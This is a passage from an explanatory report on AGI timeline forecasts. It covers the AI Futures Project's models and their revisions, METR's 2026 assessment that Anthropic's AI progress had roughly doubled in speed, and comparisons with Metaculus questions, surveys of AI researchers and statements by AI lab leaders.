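2. Project the leading company's computing power and research staff, allowing for slower growth as chips, money or energy run short.
3. Estimate how much AI speeds up coding at each level of effective compute. Faster coding allows more experiments and better software, which raises effective compute again.
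4. Run the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, and record when each run reaches an Automated Coder.

Two limits weaken the feedback in step 3. A programmer who works twice as fast still has to wait for experiments, which run on a limited number of chips. Ideas for improving the software also become harder to find. The *AI 2027* model left out both limits. In the model, doubling research speed permanently doubled the growth of software efficiency.

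It also had a bug. If AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 with a superhuman coder, the multiplier halfway between should have been 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the bug shifted the benchmarks-and-gaps median by about nine months.

With each input at its median, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the old one's January 2027. The AI Futures Project broke down the difference:

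| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller effect of AI on research before the superhuman coder | about 2 years |
| Updated inputs, mostly for time-horizon growth | about 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year |
| Limited computing power for experiments | about 1 year |

Most of the delay came from better modelling rather than disappointing AI. So titotal was right that the *AI 2027* forecast depended heavily on the structure of its model, although the largest correction was to the effect of AI on research, not the shape of the curve.

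The next step in the model after an Automated Coder is "research taste", which is skill in choosing experiments and learning from them. An AI that writes perfect code still wastes computing power if it runs the wrong experiments. In August 2026, Lifland's median estimate was that a top researcher gets four times as much value from each experiment as a typical researcher. In the model, an AI becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher when it can automate coding and match the top human researcher's taste, at which point the company no longer needs human researchers.

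The pace of progress after that depends on whether AI improves its own research taste faster than ideas become harder to find. With median inputs it does not, and if taste were the only factor, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the one before. But in 38% of the simulations, the doublings get faster. The gap between a Superhuman AI Researcher and superintelligence could therefore be a few months, or much longer if progress has to wait for more chips.

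The milestone closest to most definitions of AGI is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The model covers research at an AI company, so the forecasters have to convert research ability into general ability, a conversion they call "very rough". This makes their dates for AGI less reliable than their dates for automated coding.

### A worked example

The basic calculation takes only a few numbers. METR's result for Claude Mythos in May 2026 gives a starting horizon of 3.1 hours at an 80% success rate. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, give Kokotajlo's estimates that the horizon doubles every four months and that an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one work-year, or 2,000 hours:

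2,000 / 3.1 = 645, and log₂ 645 = 9.3 doublings

9.3 × 4 months = 37 months

Counting from May 2026, that is June 2029. Before April 2026, Kokotajlo thought an Automated Coder needed three work-years. Tripling the requirement adds 1.6 doublings, or about six months, which moves the date to December 2029.

The same arithmetic gives these dates for other requirements. The last column assumes that the first doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last:

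| Horizon needed | Doublings | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 work-months | 6.3 | June 2028 | December 2027 |
| 1 work-year | 9.3 | June 2029 | June 2028 |
| 3 work-years | 10.9 | December 2029 | August 2028 |
| 10 work-years | 12.7 | July 2030 | October 2028 |
| 1,200 work-years | 19.6 | November 2032 | April 2029 |

In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder was mid-2028, about a year earlier than steady doubling gives with his own inputs. Reaching it by then requires faster-than-exponential growth or AI that speeds up research, unless the requirement is lower or the present doubling time is shorter than he assumes. The 10% rule alone gives June 2028. If the trend stays exponential, AI would have to make progress about 1.5 times as fast on average, to fit 37 months of progress into 25.

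The shape of the curve mattered just as much in the full model. In December 2025 Kokotajlo tried a plain exponential trend with his other inputs unchanged, which moved the forecast for the Automated Coder back five years, to 2034. With the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent AI systems, the plain exponential gave 2030. He leaned against reading the recent speed-up as the start of superexponential growth, because companies had greatly increased reinforcement learning, a type of training by trial and error, and he expected them to run out of room to keep expanding it at that rate.

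### Coding uplift and revenue

It is hard to base a forecast on a time horizon because nobody knows which horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes two alternatives that the group added in August 2026.

Their favourite is coding uplift, meaning how many times faster software engineers work with AI. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, the doubling time of uplift minus 1 at five months, and the uplift from an Automated Coder at 20:

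(20 − 1) / (2 − 1) = 19, and log₂ 19 = 4.25 doublings

4.25 × 5 months = 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that is May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Present uplift is 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift is 4 | September 2027 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

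The choice of threshold affects the date much less with uplift than with time horizons. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months. At four months per doubling, reaching the top of Lifland's 2025 80% range for the required time horizon would take over four and a half years longer than reaching the bottom.

However, the current uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In an April 2026 survey by Anthropic, employees reported an average of 4 times, though Kokotajlo and his co-authors acknowledged that they may overestimate the effect.

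The growth rate is also uncertain. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. But the 1.25 was a median among heavy users of Claude's coding tool and the 4 was a geometric mean, so the figures are not strictly comparable. The forecasters adjusted the doubling time to about 3.5 months because the second survey covered an unusually strong AI. Kokotajlo then chose five months for the model, partly in deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, who thought growth was slower.

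The other alternative is to extrapolate revenue. In 2025 the group tried a crude version, which assumed that AI companies' revenue, then about $20 billion a year, would keep growing 4.1-fold annually. Revenue would then reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group admitted there was "something silly" about this, because every earlier fast-growing technology sector had eventually levelled off.

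The AI Futures Project now links the leading AI developer's revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch calculates from many benchmarks. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which has been rising by about 15 points a year. The group expects revenue growth to slow, and its median estimate of the current rate is 5 to 7 times a year. It then guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. A tenfold difference in that guess changes the predicted date by 14 to 17 months. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on prices, profit margins and how many chips a company uses to serve customers.

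The three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident in them. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three use the same projections of computing power, staff and software progress, and differ only in how they set the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs. The forecasters also acknowledged that they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his own uplift figures. The group moved its dates earlier again in November 2026, according to thezvi in *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

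### Which inputs are measured and which are judged

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Present time horizon | METR's tests |
| Doubling time | METR's results, but forecasters choose which years to count |
| Horizon an Automated Coder needs | Judgement |
| Whether doublings get shorter | Mostly judgement |
| Present coding uplift | Judgement, based on surveys and a study that disagree |
| Present revenue | Company figures |
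| Revenue at an Automated Coder | Judgement |
| How much AI speeds up research | Mostly judgement |
| Research taste | Mostly judgement, with some early tests |

Forecasters have to interpret even the measured inputs. In 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic used a doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between seven months, based on METR's data since 2019, and 3.5 months, based on the data since 2024. Kokotajlo has also noted that a quirk in METR's method can shorten an AI's reported horizon when the AI gets better at some tasks.

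Time horizons also vary with the type of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, AI's 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check. It seems to be two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. If the horizon doubles every four months, a factor of 20 equals about 17 months of progress, and a factor of two or three equals four to six months. The horizon a company needs to replace its engineers therefore depends on how much of their work is easy to check.

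Inputs that forecasters set by judgment can also change quickly. Kokotajlo cut the required horizon from three years to one because one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him. That may have been reasonable, but he had no measurement showing that one year was the right figure.

The forecasters then adjust the model's output by hand. In December 2025, Lifland moved his median for an Automated Coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes he had not found. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead published his own forecast for the first time. He lowered the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60% because he thought it was too confident.

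Since August the AI Futures Project's forecasts have also assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, with no government slowdown. Samotsvety's 2023 forecast, by contrast, included the chance of a war over Taiwan. Anyone who expects regulation, war or a voluntary pause to delay AI would therefore expect an Automated Coder later than the AI Futures Project does.

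## How did forecasters' dates move from 2022 to late 2026?

Most forecasters who have published several dates for AGI moved them earlier until early 2025, later during 2025, and earlier again from January 2026. The sharpest change came in November 2026, after METR reported that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before. Eli Lifland's median date for an AI that could replace every human researcher at an AI company went from about 2030 to 2027 in under three months.

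### The record of revisions

The two fullest records are those of Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who did not become a forecaster through tournaments. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists both men's medians up to January 2026, with their reasons for most of the changes.

The records are thinner for FutureSearch and for Peter Wildeford, the forecaster whose question helped prompt Samotsvety's first numbers. FutureSearch plots both sets of medians on a chart without listing the years, so the table gives only the direction they moved.

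In the table, "AGI" means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project calls this Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI. SAR stands for Superhuman AI Researcher.

| When | AI event around then | Forecaster and milestone | Median date | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul 2022 | – | Lifland, transformative AI | 2060 → 2050 | AI did much better than he had forecast on two benchmarks |
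| Dec 2022 | ChatGPT | Kokotajlo, AGI | 2029 → 2027 | None, but he had joined OpenAI |
| Jan 2024 | GPT-4 (Mar 2023) | Lifland, AGI | 2050 → 2038 | Probably faster progress than he expected, such as GPT-4 |
| Mid-2024 | – | Lifland, AGI | 2038 → 2035 | Partly time spent with people who expected AGI sooner |
| Dec 2024 | o1 and o3 | Lifland, AGI | 2035 → 2032 | Early results from his group's model, and high RE-Bench scores |
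| Feb 2025 | – | Kokotajlo, AGI | 2027 → 2028 | The "benchmarks and gaps" argument |
| Apr 2025 | – | Lifland, AGI | 2032 → 2031 | The finished *AI 2027* model, with an allowance for its faults |
| Jul 2025 | – | Lifland, AGI | 2031 → 2033 | Corrections to the model, and "downlift" |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | Kokotajlo, AGI | 2028 → end of 2029 | A conversation with Ryan Greenblatt |
| During 2025 | – | Wildeford, most cognitive labour | Later | FutureSearch lists none |
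| Nov 2025 | – | Lifland, AGI | 2033 → 2035 | Interim results from the new AI Futures Model |
| Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | – | Kokotajlo, AGI | End of 2029 → Dec 2030 | Progress somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* |
| Jan to Apr 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | FutureSearch, most cognitive labour | Earlier | Linked to Anthropic's rapid progress |
| Apr 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kokotajlo, Automated Coder | Late 2029 → mid-2028 | Faster growth in time horizons, and Opus 4.6 |
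| Apr 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Lifland, Automated Coder | Early 2032 → mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| Nov 2026 | METR's report | Kokotajlo, SAR | End of 2028 → 2027 | Mainly METR's report |
| Nov 2026 | METR's report | Lifland, SAR | About 2030 → 2027 | Mainly METR's report |

Lifland defined his milestone differently in 2022 and 2024, so the 12-year shift in his forecast in January 2024 is partly due to the change in definition. In 2022, he gave a 20% chance by 2036 and 50% by 2050. Linear interpolation between those figures gives about 33% by 2042, close to the 32% that Samotsvety published two months later.

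Launches of new AI systems explain only some of the changes in the table. In explaining these changes, Lifland and Kokotajlo named GPT-4, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, but not ChatGPT or GPT-5. Kokotajlo's median fell to 2027 just after ChatGPT came out, and Samotsvety's group also moved its forecast earlier two months after the launch. But Kokotajlo had made his largest revision long before. His median was about 2070 in 2018, and by November 2020 he gave a 50% chance that humanity would pass a "point of no return" by 2030.

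The revisions of 2025 are harder to explain by events. OpenAI's o1 and o3 introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Yet Lifland and Kokotajlo moved their dates later for most of 2025.

Their reasons had more to do with their own methods than with the latest AI. Lifland moved his dates later after correcting errors in the *AI 2027* model, which titotal had criticised a month earlier, and again when its replacement gave later dates. "Downlift", the opposite of uplift, probably refers to a 2025 METR trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic's list of gaps between benchmark tasks and real work persuaded Kokotajlo. He said a slowdown in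 pretraining, the stage in which an AI learns from huge amounts of text, had probably shaped his intuitions too.

Newspapers made the delay look bigger than it was. The AI Futures Project says that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror all compared the old forecast's most likely year with a prediction from the new model. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI was 2027, but his median was already 2028. His median moved about two and a half years later between April 2025 and January 2026, but the shift looks like almost three and a half years when measured from his old most likely year.

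### Why the dates moved earlier in April 2026

METR released a new set of tasks in January 2026, and its results showed time horizons growing faster than before. New models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic continued the faster growth. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that both forecasters' medians for AGI also moved about a year and a half earlier, which would put them at roughly mid-2029 for Kokotajlo and mid-2033 for Lifland.

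Kokotajlo and his co-authors had other evidence too. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, was bringing in over $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. Researchers they respected at AI companies also kept predicting automated AI research sooner than they did. They gave these predictions a little weight, reasoning that if nobody at those companies expected automated coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it.

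The group had also graded the *AI 2027* story against what had happened since. Events were moving at about 65% of the story's pace, which would bring an Automated Coder in 2028. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that benchmark scores and data-centre construction had raised this average, while the uplift from AI had reached, by the group's own estimate, only 17% of what it had predicted for that point. Uplift is the measure that matters most for a feedback loop in AI research.

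### FutureSearch's tracker

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* plots median dates from 15 sources at four points between 2023 and April 2026. It includes people who had published at least two precise forecasts with uncertainty ranges, and aligns their forecasts on one definition, under which AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than humans. The author admitted that this alignment was a bit of a stretch for some forecasters.

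From 2023 to early 2025, most dates moved earlier, though Tamay Besiroglu's did not. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Wildeford, the Metaculus community and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, moved their dates later, and only Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours moved his earlier. From January to April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier, including the author. FutureSearch linked the first period to ChatGPT, the second to the models of xAI, Meta and Google, and the third to Anthropic.

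The 15 judgements in the tracker moved in a common direction, but they were not independent. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Jurkovic and FutureSearch had all worked on forecasts for *AI 2027*, and the others mostly read the same benchmarks and one another's posts. The tracker also rounds the date of each revision to the nearest of its four points in time, so a revision from January 2026 can appear under late 2025.

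### What METR found at Anthropic

The November 2026 revisions followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 people and examined internal data on test scores, training and computing power, including results for unreleased AI.

On METR's main public measure, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Taking all its evidence together, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

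The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* attributes the acceleration to three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. In a comment that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Wildeford likewise wrote that one can see that progress is faster than before only by counting the internal models. Wildeford's comment gave no new date for AGI.

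METR's best guess was that about 80% of the current acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in research, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased its training compute faster than before. Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant. In informal polls, employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them 12 times as productive, but METR considered these estimates very weak evidence because employees put little effort into them.

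METR cautioned that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR saw nothing that would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the project.

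The estimated speed-up also depends on how it is measured. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an article on the little-known news site Bot Mutiny, reports that METR's alternative analyses gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times. The figure was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR suggested that this figure was lower either because earlier scores may have understated Anthropic's abilities, which would make its later progress look too fast, or because Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

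### From a speed-up to a date

The AI Futures Project needed to isolate the part of the speed-up that came from AI. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling of the pace, it multiplies the pace by 1.8 if the contributions add, or by 2^0.8 = 1.74 if they multiply. The group used 1.7. The multiplicative calculation gives 1.2 for the low end of METR's range and 2.4 for the high end.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, in the August forecasts, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of an AI-driven speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026 at less than 4%. By the new figure, real progress was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

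A 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress also requires far more than a 1.7-fold speed-up in researchers' work. Ajeya Cotra, whose model of computing power appears earlier and who now works at METR, explained why in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a post giving her own views. Better AI comes from more training compute and from better software. If compute grows no faster than before, software must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Better software in turn takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the company has no extra computing power for experiments, the speed-up in software is the square root of the speed-up in labour:

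software speed-up = √(labour speed-up), so labour speed-up = (2 to 3)² = 4 to 9

Cotra raised this to about 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and noted that it was close to the employees' figure of 12. That agreement is only slightly reassuring, because METR has a low opinion of those polls. For comparison, Kokotajlo had assumed in August that AI made software engineers twice as fast.

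Lifland and his co-authors then estimated when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive, using several methods:

| Method | What it does | SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Extends the recent rate of progress in a straight line until AI chooses experiments as well as the best researchers | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Extends employees' own reports of how much faster they work, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
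| Automation levels | Extends Anthropic's figures for the share of research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | Assumes that each point on the capabilities index adds more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Follows the feedback from better AI to faster research | Sometime in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Keeps only the simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

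The estimates span about 16 months. The research-taste method gives two dates, one with uncertainty in its inputs and one without. The date for uplift per index point is December if employees' reports are accurate, and July if AI had contributed almost nothing a year earlier. In the July case, all of the present uplift appeared within a year, so the curve is steeper.

The first four methods ignore the extra progress that further automation would bring, so they are cautious in that respect. But they depend heavily on data from Anthropic, and the labour-uplift method uses employees' estimates, which the authors thought might be too high. If those data are misleading, several of the methods will be wrong together.

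The filtered model is the most elaborate method and gives the earliest date. The group kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. In the typical remaining simulation, AI was already as good as the median human researcher at choosing experiments by September. It therefore needed less improvement to match the best researchers, and further automation sped up that improvement.

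Filtering the simulations is a weak way to update on a surprising result. The surviving simulations come from the extreme end of a model that the modelers now think was wrong, and they had not settled on an explanation for the error. Filtering changes only the model's inputs, so any fault in its structure carries over into the February date. When the modelers also required the simulations to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates came out later, because this implied slower growth from then on.

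All the authors now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI, which could do all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028. The slowdown condition matters because Amodei had called on the industry in September to slow down. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought it very unlikely that any would overturn the main conclusions.

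### The redactions and the replies

Readers can check little of the evidence behind METR's conclusions because, METR said, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate is missing, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the hidden data. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes would hurt Anthropic commercially and give other companies a roadmap for going faster.

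Readers have to rely on METR's judgement, so its independence matters. It took no money from Anthropic, though the company gave it free use of its AI. According to Mother Jones, a co-author received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR says that anyone who receives such an offer would now have to step aside. None of this suggests that METR exaggerated. Both Anthropic and METR's staff could have reasons to prefer a calmer conclusion, and METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

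thezvi agreed with the direction of the new forecasts but not their size. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under 50%", and said he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. He worried that some people had gone from treating superintelligence in 2027 as a possibility to treating it as the baseline. Past observations are noisy, thezvi argued, and a small error in the rate of acceleration can move the date a long way.

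Ramez Naam, a technology writer, objected to using benchmarks at all. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he used data OpenAI and Google had published on real work inside their companies. He estimated that AI could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with an 80% success rate. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on the Epoch index and METR's tests were 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google figure, or roughly nine and six hours.

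Part of this gap comes from how METR measures a task, which is by how long it takes a generally skilled programmer. A specialist who knows the project might finish up to ten times faster, which still leaves a gap of three to four times. If the full 33-fold gap stayed constant, it would delay the forecasts by about 20 months (five doublings at four months each) without undermining them.

Naam's more serious argument is about growth. He found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either METR's trend or the *AI 2027* story predicted. If that continued, the gap would widen and the simple extrapolations would fail. But a few months of data can't show that it will continue. People also choose which tasks to give an AI, and they may hand over harder ones as it improves, which would hold down the measured success rate. And an AI that fails at many long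 tasks can still speed up a researcher who corrects it along the way.

Naam also doubted that AI had caused most of Anthropic's acceleration. He thought much of it came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals, and cited the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that greater spending and other inputs seemed to explain much of the faster pace. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that is only one kind of input. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers together gives the catching-up argument some support. If that figure is right and AI caused 80% of that speedup, AI would be speeding up progress by about 1.3 times, near the top of the 1.15 to 1.3 range Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year.

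The best comparison is OpenAI's report, published later in November. OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's, according to Mother Jones, though many employees were using AI worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. Either Anthropic has pulled ahead in using AI for research, or the twofold figure partly reflects how Anthropic's scores behave. Only one company has to accelerate for a forecast about whichever company leads to hold, but evidence from a single company is more likely to be a fluke.

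Davidson, whose toy model appears in the table, wrote in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that the METR report strongly supported an earlier date for automating AI research, because AI was already better at research than he had realised and was improving faster. He thought it gave only moderate support to the view that progress would then keep accelerating until superintelligence. Researchers had achieved a twofold speed-up without running short of computing power for experiments, which counts against the strictest views of that bottleneck, but a shortage could still appear later. On Davidson's reading, the evidence supports the 2027 date for a Superhuman AI Researcher more strongly than the 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028.

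### Do the swings show responsiveness or instability?

FutureSearch noted that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they can, they should make the change now. Lifland moved his date earlier five times in a row between July 2022 and April 2025. If each move were equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction one time in 16. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that he was slow to accept how fast AI was improving.

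The test strictly applies to probabilities, not median dates. Someone who always gives AGI a 6.7% chance of arriving in the next 12 months has a median ten years away. After a year without AGI, her median date is predictably one year later. So a forecaster may reasonably drift towards later dates in quiet years, but this cannot explain a long run of shifts to earlier dates.

The 2025 swing towards later dates looks more like instability. Lifland's main reasons were corrections to one model and the results of a new one, while AI capabilities were accelerating. It is right to change a date after finding a mistake, but the change reflects the forecaster's tools rather than AI progress. In April and November 2026, by contrast, the forecasters were mostly reacting to new measurements.

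The size of the November move is harder to justify from the report alone. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1.7-fold speed-up a 4% chance, or odds of 1 to 24. If she then sees evidence that is ten times as likely to appear if the speed-up is real as if it is not, her odds rise to 10 to 24, a probability of 29%. To become 80% sure, she would need evidence 96 times as likely. A report that gives a range of 1.3 to 3 and redacts much of its evidence is unlikely to provide that. Anyone who accepted the 1.7 figure must therefore also have stopped trusting the August model, or had other evidence. The stated reasons for the move included both.

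thezvi thought they should have moved sooner. Anthropic had already published an estimate of at least 1.5 times in September, six weeks before METR's report, and he asked why people needed METR to confirm what the companies were saying. There is a good answer. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and an outside team with access to its data is worth more than the company's word. But a forecaster who gave Anthropic's claims even moderate weight would have moved part of the way in September and had less far to go in November.

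Large panels change their forecasts more slowly, partly because their members' errors and enthusiasms cancel out. The LEAP panel's expectations of AI's impact rose only modestly between summer 2025 and spring 2026, and about three quarters of its members barely changed their answers. This could be due to good judgement or slowness to react. The panel's AGI question closed in May 2026, six months before METR's report, so its medians of 2047 and 2050 don't reflect the evidence that changed Lifland's and Kokotajlo's forecasts.

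## How do these dates compare with Metaculus, researcher surveys and lab leaders?

In October 2026 the Metaculus community's median date for AGI was November 2030, and most of the lab leaders who have named a date chose one before 2030. The superforecaster panels' medians are later, from 2041 (Samotsvety) to about 2085 (Good Judgment). AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave 2042. The dates differ partly because the groups answered different questions in different years. They also reflect disagreement, since some of the earliest dates are for the most demanding definitions of AGI.

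### The two Metaculus questions

Metaculus has asked two questions about AGI since 2020. The weaker one asks when a single AI system will be able to pass a fairly easy Turing test, solve sentence puzzles, do well on the maths section of the SAT (a US college entrance exam) and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The stronger one requires the system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which participants can send images and audio as well as text, according to a copy of the question on the play-money betting site Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The system must also have wide knowledge, programming ability and general robotic skills.

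On 26 October 2026, the Metaculus median was 3 September 2027 for the weaker question, based on about 1,800 forecasters. The median for the stronger question was 8 November 2030, based on about 1,900 forecasters, with quartiles of March 2028 and October 2036.

The lower quartile for the weaker question was 23 September 2026, a month before the date of the forecast. Taken literally, this means the community saw a 25% chance that someone had already announced a qualifying system. Users may really have believed this, since the site may settle a question long after the event, or some may have left old forecasts in place.

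The median for the stronger question has moved a great deal:

| Forecast as of | Median date |
|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | Mid-2057 |
| Spring 2023 | October 2031 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | 2033 |
| October 2026 | November 2030 |

The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the first two figures, and 80,000 Hours reported the one for February 2026. The others come from copies of Metaculus's own pages, including *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) and the question page by Anthony (2020). The Metaculus community's forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026, as Lifland's and Kokotajlo's did.

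By contrast, the median for the weaker question, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), was 19 April 2027 at the end of August 2025 and moved more than four months later over the next 14 months. The expected wait still fell, from about 20 months to about 10.

### The surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers four times since 2016. It collected the newest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, the organisers emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published in one of six leading AI venues in 2023. They received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those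 companies now publish less in these venues.

The survey asks about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than humans. The forecast date for a 50% chance of reaching it was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest one.

When the survey asked instead when every occupation could be automated, the answer was 2098, 56 years later than for every task. The gap was 69 years in the 2023 survey and over a century in 2022. The survey's organisers don't know why it is so large, and it is hard to explain because an occupation is made up of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, treats full automation as the later milestone because it also requires businesses to adopt the technology. But the survey asked when occupations would become automatable,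 so this explains the gap only if many respondents overlooked the wording. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have been thinking of jobs such as the priesthood, which people would want a human to do.

Cybernews, an online publication, ran a newer and much smaller poll of 103 AI researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. The middle respondent therefore expected it between about 2029 and 2031. That is over a decade earlier than the AI Impacts date, though the Cybernews definition is easier to meet.

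### What lab leaders have said

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, told the Wall Street Journal in October 2026 that AGI would arrive in two to three years. He had long said at least five to ten years, and early in 2026 he said three to five, according to 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*. Because months passed between the two 2026 forecasts, the middle of his range moved only about one year, from early 2030 to spring 2029. Koray Kavukcuoglu replaced Hassabis as head of the lab in August, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*.

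Hassabis also has one of the hardest definitions of AGI to meet. He would give an AI only the scientific knowledge available before 1901 and see whether it could work out, without hints, what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity.

Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI", meaning AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Co-founder Jack Clark confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly this view. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes Anthropic's forecast as the only official AGI date from an AI company that its author knew of, and is sceptical of it.

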